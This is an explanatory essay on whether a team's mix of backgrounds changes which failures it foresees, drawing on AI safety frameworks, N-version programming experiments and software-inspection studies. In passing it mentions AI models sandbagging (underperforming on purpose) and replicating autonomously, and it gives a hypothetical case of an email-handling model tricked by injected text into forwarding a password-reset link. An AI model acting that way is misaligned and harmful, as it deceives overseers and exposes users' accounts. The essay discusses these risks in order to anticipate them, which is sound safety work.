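# Team composition and the anticipation of safety failures

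## The claim about team composition, and how it differs from the fairness argument

Team composition is the mix of people on a team, including their training, roles, experience, ways of thinking, and demographic traits such as gender, ethnicity and age. Organisational psychologists have studied for decades how composition relates to the quality of a team's work. A narrower question is whether it changes which failures a team foresees, or catches before they do harm. This question arises in any design review or plant inspection, and also at the companies that build the most capable AI models, which employ small groups to work out in advance what those models might do wrong.

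Such a group is a frontier safety team, the staff of an AI developer or outside evaluator who look for dangerous capabilities and behaviour in the most capable models. Their work begins with a list of threats. At OpenAI, staff write threat models, which trace how a model could contribute to severe harm, and run capability evaluations, which test whether a given model can do what the threat model requires. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development. Frontier safety teams also do red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses, and they review incidents. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, SiliconANGLE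 (2025) summed up the job as "anticipating potential harms" from the company's models. OpenAI (2026) kept the framework as its foundation when it explained in May how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union.

The later stages of this work depend on the list. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds a set of Research Categories, areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking. They include sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, and autonomous replication. OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests for them. The company also moved persuasion risks out of the framework and now handles them through usage rules and misuse investigations. Outsiders can see and dispute that deliberate choice, but when nobody has thought of a failure, there is no decision to dispute.

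*AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the voluntary guidance on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the same dependence. Organisations first "map" a system's risks and then "measure" them, and the safety evaluations at the measuring stage cover the mapped risks. A failure missing from the map gets no test and no safeguard, and the system passes. Colleagues can notice and fix a badly designed test, but they have nothing to examine when a test is missing.

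The claim is that changing the mix of people on a team, while keeping its size and its members' individual ability the same, changes which failures the team foresees or catches. NIST endorses a cautious version of this, saying that a diverse team can create opportunities to "surface problems and identify existing and emergent risks".

### Four steps from a problem to a decision

A team's mix of people can prevent a failure only if a member notices the problem and says so. The team then has to combine the warning with what its other members know, and someone with authority has to act on it.

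Suppose a team is about to approve an AI model that can read and send a customer's email. One member used to investigate bank fraud, and she sees that a stranger could trick the model into forwarding a password-reset link. She joined last month and the release is on Friday, so she may keep quiet. If she speaks, her point may sound minor until a colleague mentions that the test accounts never received password resets, so no test could have shown the problem. Even if they put this together, their manager may still release the model.

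The chance that a team completes a chain of this sort is the product of the chances of success at each step. In an invented example, somebody in a uniform team notices a given problem 40% of the time and speaks up about it 90% of the time, and pooling and action each succeed 80% of the time. The team heads off 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 23%, of such problems. A more mixed team notices 55% of them, but its members feel less sure of their standing and speak up only 60% of the time. With the other steps unchanged, it heads off about 21%. A researcher who measured only noticing would prefer the mixed team, even though the uniform team heads off slightly more problems.

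In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) describe two competing theories of how diversity affects teams. In one, members who differ bring a larger common toolkit and are less likely to suffer from collective blind spots. The other, social identity theory, starts from people's preference for those who share their group identity, which can lead to communication barriers or open conflict. The researchers add that some barriers may help, because members then have to spell out assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. A larger toolkit should mainly affect what members notice, and group loyalties should mainly affect who speaks and whose warnings the others take up.

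### Kinds of diversity, and two ways to catch a failure

The word "diversity" can refer to several kinds of difference among team members. Demographic diversity means differences in traits such as gender, ethnicity, age or nationality. Job-related diversity means differences in field of study, function or length of service. Cognitive diversity means differences in knowledge, values, personality or way of solving problems. Researchers measure cognitive diversity in different ways; Wallrich and colleagues, for example, include education level as well as personality traits. They expect the effects of job-related diversity to vary a good deal with the task and setting, so they find it of limited theoretical interest. But they also note that managers can influence it more easily than the other kinds, which makes it the obvious candidate for anyone staffing a safety team.

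Real people differ in all these ways at once. A Nigerian nurse who joins a team of British software engineers changes its nationality mix, its professional mix and probably its habits of thought. If the team then finds more problems, that alone does not show which of these changes was responsible. Official guidance tends not to specify which kind of difference matters. NIST recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about AI risk and, in a single parenthesis, gives demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds as examples. A reader could easily mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about the rest.

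Anticipating a failure, which means naming it before it happens, also differs from detecting one that already exists. An inspector who finds a crack in a weld has detected it, while an engineer who predicts from the drawings that the weld will crack in cold weather has anticipated it. Red teaming involves both, because the weakness is already in the model but the tester has to imagine what to try. Detection is easier to study, because researchers can plant a fault and see who finds it. A result about detection may also hold for anticipation, but that requires a separate argument.

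### Fairness, performance and coverage

People who favour mixed teams often give several reasons together. The fairness argument is that everyone should have an equal opportunity to do the work, and that the people a system affects should have a say in it. The performance argument is that diverse teams do better work on average. The coverage argument is that people with different backgrounds overlook different problems, so together they miss fewer. Coverage means the share of real problems that at least one team member finds. Any of the three arguments can be right while the others are wrong. The claim about safety failures rests on the coverage argument.

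Suppose a careful experiment showed that women and men who inspect software find the same defects at the same rate, and that mixed teams are no faster or more accurate than single-sex ones. For gender, the coverage and performance arguments would both fail. Refusing to hire women would be exactly as unjust as before. The residents near a chemical works can likewise claim a say in its safety plan even if they raise nothing that the engineers had overlooked. Wallrich and colleagues make the same point before they present any results: whether diverse teams outperform others "does not change the moral and legal case" for equal opportunities. (What employers may lawfully do to change the mix of a team is a further matter.)

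Coverage can also rise without any gain in fairness or average performance. Suppose four engineers review the design of a water-treatment plant, and the company replaces two of them with a microbiologist and a former plant operator who come from the same town and the same sort of family as the engineers. The new team finds more distinct faults, but it also argues more, finishes late and gets a lower rating from its manager. The change doesn't make the team fairer, because neither new member had been unjustly denied a place on it.

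Finally, a team's performance can improve while its coverage of possible failures stays the same. A mixed sales team may outsell a uniform one because its members know more kinds of customer, yet foresee the same faults in the product.

Evidence for or against one argument therefore has little bearing on the others. In *Getting Serious About Diversity*, Ely and Thomas (2020), who were among the first scholars to show potential benefits, examined recent statements by chief executives in favour of hiring more women and people of colour. They concluded that robust research supported none of the claims. This counts against the performance argument as executives make it, as does the positive but tiny average that Wallrich and colleagues calculated from 615 reports. Neither finding settles the coverage argument, because most teams in such research were not looking for failures and nobody counted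 what they missed.

Treating the two arguments as one also has practical consequences. NIST's advice that a diverse team should inform risk decisions appears under a heading about "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed NIST to revise the framework and remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, FedScoop reported, and a revision is in progress. If the revisers delete everything under that heading as a statement about equity, they will also delete the advice to consult several disciplines, which doesn't depend on a view about equity.

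### What happens when employers justify diversity by its usefulness

The coverage argument values people for what they contribute. In *The business case for diversity backfires* (2022), the business-school researchers Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan tested how such reasoning affects those people. They distinguish a "business case", in which an organisation values diversity because it helps performance, from a "fairness case", in which it values diversity because that is the right thing to do. They first used an algorithm to analyse the diversity statements of the Fortune 500 companies. About 80% made the business case and less than 5% the fairness case, according to the American Psychological Association's summary, *Diversity messages may backfire when companies focus on diversity's benefits* (2022).

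Five online experiments followed. Participants read a randomly assigned version of a statement from a fictional company, then rated how much they expected to belong there and how much they wanted to join. The samples were 151 LGBTQ+ professionals, 371 job seekers in science and engineering, 509 people in a repeat of the test among women in those fields, 480 African American students, and 1,019 people in a last experiment that also included White participants. In each under-represented group, readers of the business case expected to belong less than readers of the fairness case, and this went with less interest in joining. Men in science and engineering showed no difference. White Americans, surveyed after the murder of George Floyd, seemed to find the business case threatening.

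Georgeac and Rattan trace the effect to social identity threat, the worry that others will judge you and your work based on your group membership. The fairness case also raised this worry, but about half as much. In an interview with Time, Georgeac said that a statement of commitment with no justification did better than either case. She also described an experiment from her doctoral work in which women read either the business case or the fairness case just before a practice job interview for a consulting post. Interviewers who did not know which statement the women had read gave lower ratings to those who had seen the business case. Men's ratings did not change.

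These findings concern what could happen when a team recruits by the coverage argument, not whether the argument is true. Most of the experiments recorded what strangers expected after reading about an invented company, and the researchers did not follow anyone into a real team to see whether they raised problems. Still, the practice interviews suggest that the message can affect how people perform as well as how they feel. If a safety team tells a new member she is there to supply the female perspective, she might speak less candidly, and the team could lose the benefit it hoped to get from what she notices. The risk looks smaller for job-related diversity, because Georgeac attributes the harm to tying particular social identities to particular contributions at work, and telling a toxicologist that the team needs toxicology does not do that.

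In Catalyst's *How to Talk About Diversity With Employees to Achieve Your Company's Objectives*, a survey of 6,800 employees in 11 countries, nearly half wanted their organisation to use both the usefulness and fairness arguments. Among those who preferred one, more than twice as many chose fairness as usefulness. Stanford University's *Common diversity argument linked to beliefs that maintain inequality* describes the work of psychologist Jordan Starck, who advises organisations to use both, arguing that part of the public does not respond to the moral case. The survey and the advice are about persuasion, and they do not show how a message affects the people who join.

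### What good evidence would look like

A strong test of the coverage argument would assign people to teams at random. A company that hires widely may also plan better and listen more, and either habit could explain why its teams catch more failures.

The test would also need a known set of real failures, such as faults that researchers planted in a program or accidents that happened later. Without one, nobody can calculate coverage, and a team that reports a hundred baseless worries looks more vigilant than a team that reports ten sound ones. To test anticipation, the researchers could describe a system before its launch, ask participants who do not know its history to predict what went wrong, and compare their predictions with what happened.

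Finally, the researchers would count unique finds, which are real problems that only one member found. Average scores don't show these. Two reviewers who each find 8 of 20 planted faults have the same average score whether they share 7 finds or 2, but together they cover 9 faults in the first case and 14 in the second. To learn where warnings get lost, the researchers would also collect each member's private notes before the team meets and compare them with the discussion, the team's report and the final decision.

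Much research on diverse teams relies on people's opinions of their own team, and Wallrich and colleagues note that self-reports dominate earlier reviews of the field. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) is a recent example close to the subject of AI safety. It draws on interviews held in June and July 2024 with 25 software professionals from four AI projects at one company with operations in Brazil and Portugal. The projects ranged from sign language translation to facial recognition for a cosmetics firm. From the interviews, the researchers derived six roles that diversity plays in finding and reducing bias, including widening the range of perspectives, fostering empathy and acting as a safeguard.

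Some of the stories are specific and believable. One participant recalled that having a deaf colleague led the team to rethink the interaction design. Another said that working with a deaf person "completely changed" the team's methods. A third described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a skin condition that standard models had failed to represent.

But nobody in the study compared these projects with similar ones that had less diverse teams, or counted the biases that each team found or missed. De Souza Santos and colleagues asked participants how diversity influences the finding and reduction of bias, which most people in the field regard as a good thing, and they concede that this may have led participants to stress the benefits. Participants reported no conflict or tension, although other studies of diverse software teams have found both. The interviews were not anonymous,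 so some participants may have given socially acceptable answers. The researchers maintain that they asked their questions neutrally. They also say that they had too little evidence to examine gender, ethnicity or any other single dimension of diversity in depth.

The main weakness of an opinion study is that people cannot report a failure their whole team overlooked, and anonymity and better questions would not fix this. A member of a uniform team may sincerely believe that it missed nothing, and a member of a mixed team may credit a colleague's background for finding a flaw that anyone would have found. The interviews are more useful as a source of hypotheses to test. Researchers could, for instance, give the same sign language prototype to several teams, some with a deaf member and some without, and count the design flaws each team finds.

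## When reviewers miss the same things: the mathematics of overlapping errors

Multiplying reviewers' miss rates gives the share of faults they would all miss only if their misses are independent. If two reviewers each find 8 of 20 faults, each misses 60%, so under independence both would miss 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the pair would find about 13. Three such reviewers would all miss 22%, and ten would all miss less than 1%. A company could then make a safety team as thorough as it liked by hiring more people of the same kind. But people of the same kind tend to miss the same faults, so adding them helps less than this calculation predicts.

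Multiplying reviewers' individual miss rates gives the chance that all of them miss a fault only if their errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't make the next reviewer more or less likely to miss it too. Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Supporters hoped that separate teams would make separate mistakes, but often they don't, and the mathematics that explains why also applies to people looking for faults.

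### Two reviewers of the same kind

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the fact that some inputs to a program are harder to handle than others. Applied to reviewers, the argument gives each possible failure a difficulty, which is the chance that a reviewer picked at random from some population will miss it. An obvious failure might have a difficulty of 0.1 and a subtle one 0.7. Two reviewers from that population who work separately will both miss the subtle failure with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The chance that both miss a typical failure is the average of these squares over all the failures. The average of a set of squares always equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how widely the values spread. So:

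chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of difficulty

The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every failure is equally hard to spot. In any realistic case, two similar reviewers will therefore miss the same failures more often than multiplying their miss rates predicts, even if they never speak to each other. If the first reviewer missed a failure, it was probably hard to spot, so the second is more likely to miss it too.

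Overlapping errors can greatly increase the number of program versions needed for a reliable majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programs that each fail on about 2 inputs in 10,000, with most inputs easy and a few much harder. An engineer who assumed the programs failed independently would order 5 versions to push the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but would actually need 17.

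### Two kinds of reviewer

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method now has its own set of difficulties. For one reviewer of type A and one of type B, the result is:

chance that both miss = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance of their difficulties

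The covariance is positive when failures that are hard for one type of reviewer to spot tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance reduces the overlap, which a variance can never do, so two reviewers of different types may both miss a failure less often than they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose that failures come in two equally common classes. Type A reviewers miss 70% of the first class and 10% of the second, and type B reviewers are the reverse. Everyone misses 40% on average, so a test of individual ability could not tell the two types apart. Under independence, any pair would miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The difficulties lie 0.3 either side of the average, which makes the variance 0.09 and the covariance −0.09. Two As therefore miss 25%, and an A with a B misses 7%. The gap widens with four people:

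| Team of four | Misses in first class | Misses in second class | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four As | 24.0% | 0.01% | 12.0% |
| Two As and two Bs | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Any four, if misses were independent | – | – | 2.6% |

Together, the four As find almost everything in the second class but remain weak on the first. Adding more As improves the team slowly, and it takes 13 As to match the mixed team of four.

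The example favours mixing because A and B are equally good on average. A hypothetical type C reviewer misses 60% of the first class and 95% of the second. C is better than A where A is weak, and the covariance between them is negative. Even so, an A and a C together miss 25.8% of failures, slightly more than two As. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the same warning to engineers choosing between development methods, that a very different method can still be a poor choice if its results are bad enough. They add that engineers cannot assume a negative covariance in a real project without measuring it.

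An experiment on railway signalling software came close to measuring this overlap in people. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, reanalysed data from 63 computer science students who had received the same basic instruction in signalling. Then 27 learned to check code by reading it and 36 learned to test it by running it. Each student looked for eight faults in each of two programs. The experimenters had planted these faults, basing them on the kinds they had seen at real contractors. The two groups tended to miss different faults. In one program, 94% of testers missed a fault that only 15% of checkers missed.

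From these miss rates, the researchers calculated that two checkers would miss 24.4% of the faults, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. If their misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have missed 20.6%, so the covariance was negative. In the first of the two programs it was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still did best. The same fault-by-fault rates imply that four checkers would miss about 11% of the faults and two of each about 5%. That is about half as many, though the gain is much smaller than in the A and B example.

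The mixed pair's advantage also depended on which faults were common. Checkers were bad at finding faults in train route labels, and these were a quarter of all faults. When the researchers recalculated for a program in which label faults made up half the total, two testers did marginally better than a mixed pair, missing 19.2% of faults against 19.4%. A manager choosing the best mix therefore has to know something about the likely faults as well as the staff.

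The participants were students who had trained for different tasks, and the pairs existed only in the calculation. But the result shows that people with similar backgrounds can acquire different blind spots from the way they work. A company might get some of the benefit of a mixed team by giving its existing staff different methods.

All these figures count a failure as caught when at least one reviewer finds it. Among three As, at least one will notice a failure in the first class 66% of the time. If the team acts only on warnings that most members share, it will catch the failure only 22% of the time, which is worse than one A working alone, at 30%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in programs. On inputs that more than half of the versions get wrong, adding versions to a majority vote makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

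A frontier safety team meets some of the mathematical model's conditions and could arrange to meet others. It can let one person's finding trigger an investigation. It can also have people write down their concerns separately before any meeting, although in practice colleagues share a threat list and hear each other's opinions. The miss rates are the hardest to obtain because, although researchers can plant weaknesses in an AI model and record who finds them, nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things a new AI model might do. A failure that neither type of reviewer can imagine has a difficulty of 1 for both, and no mixture of the two will catch it.

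### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence is an experiment that the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each to write a program that would decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on the same million cases and compared their answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

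Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*, a 2026 blog post on the experiment. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

The programmers had varied backgrounds but still made some of the same errors. They ranged from undergraduates to doctoral students, and those with degrees held them in fields including astronomy, biology, management science, mathematics and computing. Their work experience ran from none to more than ten years. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion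 Laboratory, shared several faults with others. However, the researchers did not publish each programmer's background alongside the faults, and everyone had taken courses in both mathematics and computer science. The experiment shows that unplanned variety did not make errors independent, but it did not test teams chosen to cover different weaknesses.

Knight and Leveson also examined every possible group of three versions with a majority vote. As Littlewood and colleagues point out in their 2001 review, these groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, but some groups did worse than some single versions.

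Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for its use of what Avizienis called "classroom programmers", the small size of the programming problem, the 200-case entry test and the lack of a disciplined development method. They argued that better practice would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use.

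In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000, far less often than the versions in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that had reported failure rates. They added that the 200 test cases were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own testing. Members of the Los Angeles group had cited their own later study as contrary evidence, but it reported similar faults and never tested whether failures were statistically independent. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, run by a team that included one of the critics, had also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

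The reply deals well with the complaint about quality but only partly with the complaint about students, because all of these university experiments used students. Knight and Leveson thought it reasonable to suppose that errors would be more random in students' programs than in professionals' programs, but had not tested this. They also limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, raises a subtler difficulty with the launch problem. The program combines many conditions with a logical "or", so an error in one condition has no visible effect whenever another condition is true. Errors in different versions therefore tend to show up on the same inputs, those where no other condition is true. Bishop calculates that this could raise the number of joint failures by a factor of ten or a hundred, and he considers the launch problem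 something of a worst case. But the NASA program had little of this masking, and its versions still failed together. A majority vote of three versions cut the failure rate there by a factor of only four. In a later flight-control experiment with a stricter development process, the factor was about 13, so the critics were partly right about discipline, though some overlap remained.

### Why the errors coincided

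Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to two causes in the code. Sometimes programmers made the same logical mistake because part of the problem was hard. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. In other cases the mistakes looked unrelated, and even occurred in different parts of the program, but caused failures on the same unusual inputs. The researchers concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce such faults.

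For a safety team, this implies that a second office or different software is unlikely to change what people overlook unless it also changes how they understand the problem. If all the members learned to think of misuse as bad requests from users, they may overlook an attack hidden in a web page that the model reads, even if they work in different offices.

A shared specification can also produce shared errors. Knight and Leveson believed that their specification, which had already been used in an earlier experiment, had not caused the shared errors in theirs. In other experiments, the specification often did cause them. In a German reactor-protection experiment that Bishop reviews, 12 of the 104 initial faults came from the specification, but after acceptance testing it accounted for 10 of the remaining 18. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the faults that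 came from the specification.

In another project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor program from the same requirements. All the faults the researchers found by comparing the programs came from gaps and ambiguities in those requirements. The teams had interpreted the gaps differently, so five faults appeared in only one program and two appeared in two programs. The comparison exposed problems that one team working alone might never have noticed. It is unclear whether nationality played a part, since the teams also differed in many other ways.

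A threat list affects a safety team much as the specification affected these programmers. If every red teamer works from the same list, they will all miss what it leaves out. Asking some of them to start without it takes little effort.

### The same test with AI programmers

AI coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, have made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original launch specification to 23 AI models, working through five agent systems, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case entry test. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million cases, as Knight and Leveson had.

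More than half of the 48 versions never failed. Among the rest, two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language did little to help. Of the 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. Using different agent systems helped only slightly, with identical failures in 55% of pairs from different systems and 65% of pairs from the same system.

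Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures in a million from 387 for one version to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the single-version failures came from one bad version, which failed 10,469 times, and voting is very good at suppressing a lone bad version. It could not suppress the mistake that versions had in common, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. A safety team that adds more people of the same type should likewise expect fewer individual lapses but little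 change in what they all overlook.

The researchers used only one problem and ran each combination of agent, model and language only once. They also list overlapping training data as a possible cause of shared errors. The pattern also appears outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI models substantially agree even when both are wrong.

### Averaging guesses

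The mathematical results that advocates of diverse teams cite most often come from a different tradition. One is the diversity prediction theorem of the social scientist Scott Page, which concerns people who estimate a number and then average their estimates. The theorem is an equation:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose two analysts estimate how many of 100 attempts to trick an AI model will succeed. One says 20, the other says 40, and the true number is 36. Their squared errors are 256 and 16, which average 136. Each estimate is 10 away from the group's average of 30, so the diversity is 100. Subtracting the diversity from the average squared error gives 36, which is the group's squared error, since its estimate is off by 6.

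The equation holds for any set of numbers, so it needs no assumptions about the people. More diversity does not necessarily reduce the group's error, although the equation is easy to misread that way. If the analyst who said 40 is replaced by one who says 90, diversity rises from 100 to 1,225, but the average individual error rises even more, to 1,586, and the group's estimate of 55 is now off by 19. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticises Page for a mathematical error on this subject and argues that ability and diversity play unequal parts in the equation.

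Safety teams sometimes need to estimate a number, such as the chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Averaging people's estimates suits that task but is poorly suited to finding unknown failures. If four people put the chance of some failure at zero and the fifth, who has seen it happen, puts it at 50%, the average is 10%. Averaging weakens the fifth person's warning, when the team ought to be asking what that person saw.

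### Diverse solvers against the best solvers

The other result is the Hong–Page theorem, which Page and the economist Lu Hong published in 2004 and summarized as "diversity trumps ability." In their model, people take turns improving a solution, each starting where the last one got stuck. Under certain conditions, a group picked at random from a large pool will almost certainly do better than a group of the pool's best individual performers.

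Romaniega illustrates the mechanism with four possible solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The first solver can improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, but cannot improve *b*. The second can only improve *b* to *c*, and the third can only improve *a* to *b*. If all four starting points are equally likely, the first solver averages 0.75 and the others about 0.69 each.

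Suppose that the pool contains many copies of each solver. A group of the best performers consists entirely of copies of the first solver, which all get stuck at *b*, so the group does no better than one of them. A large random group almost certainly includes both the first and second solvers, and a group with both always reaches *d*. The third solver also differs from the first, but adding it doesn't help, because the first can already do everything the third can. The random group does better only because it includes a solver that can make progress where the others are stuck.

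In a well-known 2014 critique, the mathematician Abigail Thompson used simple examples to argue that the theorem has little content beyond its assumptions. She also pointed out that it holds only if no two solutions have the same value, a condition Hong and Page had not stated. She criticized the accompanying computer simulations too, arguing that the groups in them did well because they were chosen at random, not because they were diverse.

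Page and others responded. Daniel Kuehn published a reply in 2017, and in 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer defended the simulations, arguing that the random groups succeeded because of their diversity after all. Romaniega observes that the replies concentrated on the simulations, and he returns to the theorem. He shows that its assumptions together guarantee that the random group always finds the perfect solution and agrees on it unanimously. When he removes the copies and adopts conditions he considers more realistic, he proves the opposite, that ability trumps diversity.

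For a safety team, the dispute over simulations matters less than Hong and Page's assumptions, few of which a team meets. They assume that everyone ranks solutions the same way. People who review AI models often disagree about whether a danger is serious or even plausible, so one reviewer may not recognise another's improvement. Hong and Page also assume that no solver ever makes a solution worse, but a confident reviewer can talk a team out of a correct warning. Finally, their result requires the best performers to be copies of one another. A team that hires everyone through the same coding interview might come close to that, but candidates with top scores still differ.

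Hong and Page's remaining assumption is that, for every imperfect solution, somebody in the pool can improve it. An employer who recruits from a few university departments has no such guarantee. If nobody in those departments would think of a particular failure, a team of their graduates will miss it, whether the employer picks them at random or picks the best.

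## Whether reviewers' backgrounds change the software defects they find

In a software inspection, several people closely read a document or a program and write down every defect they notice, so their lists show who missed what. They often inspect the requirements specification, which sets out what a program must do, because a mistake there spreads into the design and the code. The specification for a car's cruise control, for instance, might describe what happens when the driver brakes but not when the speed sensor fails. Inspectors usually read alone, then meet to pool their findings, and whoever wrote the document fixes the defects.

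Inspections give researchers the closest thing to a controlled test of the coverage argument. Every participant reads the same document, whose defects the researchers have planted or identified beforehand. Each participant submits a separate list of defects, so the researchers can treat any group of participants as a team by combining their lists, even though the members never met.

Inspections only test how well reviewers detect existing defects. Finding an omission comes closest to anticipation, since the reader has to think of something the writer didn't. But even then the inspector knows there are defects to find and has only a few pages to search. Someone trying to imagine what a new AI model might do has neither advantage.

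The share of defects found also varies widely between inspections, from 8.5% to 92.7% with a median of 30% in *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016). Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, notes that inspectors differ considerably even when they use the same technique. Some of his data suggested that very detailed instructions help novices and hold back experienced inspectors. In a small experiment, a few good inspectors can therefore easily make a team's mix of backgrounds look effective.

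### Inspectors with and without computing degrees

In *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008) had more than 70 professionals at Microsoft inspect requirements. Those with degrees in subjects unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than the computer science graduates. Neither a master's degree or doctorate nor industry experience made a significant difference. The only kind of experience that helped was writing requirements.

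Albayrak and Carver (2014), in *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections*, repeated the experiment with 69 developers at three companies in Turkey, using most of the original materials and procedures. Again, inspectors with degrees in fields related to software engineering did worse than the rest. This time experience also mattered, as did the company and the inspector's English proficiency.

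Agreement between two experiments on professionals in different countries is unusual in this field, although the two research teams shared a member. The reason for the result is less clear. Programmers may fill the gaps in a vague requirement from habit, while people with other training stop and ask what it means. Or the difference may come from hiring. A software company that mostly recruits computer science graduates may hire other people only if they are exceptional, or may give them jobs that involve more careful reading. Researchers cannot assign degrees at random, so they cannot fully rule out the hiring explanation.

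Even if the degree itself makes the difference, the finding is about individuals. Suppose computing graduates find 30% of every kind of defect and non-computing graduates find 40%, with independent misses. Four computing graduates would together find 76% of the defects, two of each would find 82%, and four non-computing graduates would find 87%. The mixed team beats the computing graduates only because its non-computing members are better inspectors, and a team of only non-computing graduates does best. To support the coverage argument, the experiments would have to show that the two groups find different defects.

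### Mixing majors and mixing methods

Li, Li and Huang (2025) studied teams directly in an experiment published in *Energies*, *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity in the Requirements Phase*. They started from an older study in which one team of three inspectors found 35% of the defects in a document and nine separate teams together found 78%. If the nine teams' misses had been independent, the teams would have found 98%. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the participants all being senior students on the same computer science programme and using the same inspection method. The older study had no mixed teams for comparison, so they set out to test this guess.

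The participants were 23 undergraduates at Ohio State University, 11 in computer science, 10 in electrical engineering and 2 in mechanical engineering. Over three days of video sessions, they learned two ways to inspect a specification. The first was to answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions while reading. The second was to build a working model of the specification in a software tool, run it through many scenarios, and look for wrong behaviour in the output. The students then inspected six documents, including the specifications for an elevator and for the protection system of a small nuclear reactor. The defects were real mistakes, not planted ones. Every student used both methods, on different documents.

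Li and colleagues then merged the students' lists into every possible pair and calculated the share of defects that both members missed:

| Pair | Short documents | Medium documents | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, two computer science students | 16% | 46% | 55% |
| Checklist, two electrical engineering students | 13% | 44% | 56% |
| Checklist, one of each | 15% | 48% | 57% |
| Tool, two computer science students | 4% | 25% | 22% |
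| Tool, two electrical engineering students | 3% | 26% | 24% |
| Tool, one of each | 6% | 27% | 25% |
| Any majors, both using the checklist | 15% | 50% | 53% |
| Any majors, both using the tool | 5% | 26% | 29% |
| Any majors, one checklist and one tool | 3% | 22% | 25% |

Pairing reviewers with different majors did not help. In five of the six comparisons, mixed pairs missed slightly more defects than both kinds of same-major pair. This is probably chance, because the overlap formula implies that, with enough people, mixed pairs can't miss more than the average of the two kinds of same-major pair.

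Li and colleagues conclude that mixed and uniform teams perform the same, but their data are too thin to establish that. Their tests of team performance had a statistical power of 5% to 18%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the size they observed. They take this low power as a sign that they are unlikely to have overlooked a difference, but low power makes overlooking one more likely. The majors were also fairly similar. Both groups were engineering students who had just taken the same inspection course, and Li and colleagues suggest that this common training outweighed whatever the students had learned separately. Adding a nurse or a lawyer might have a different effect.

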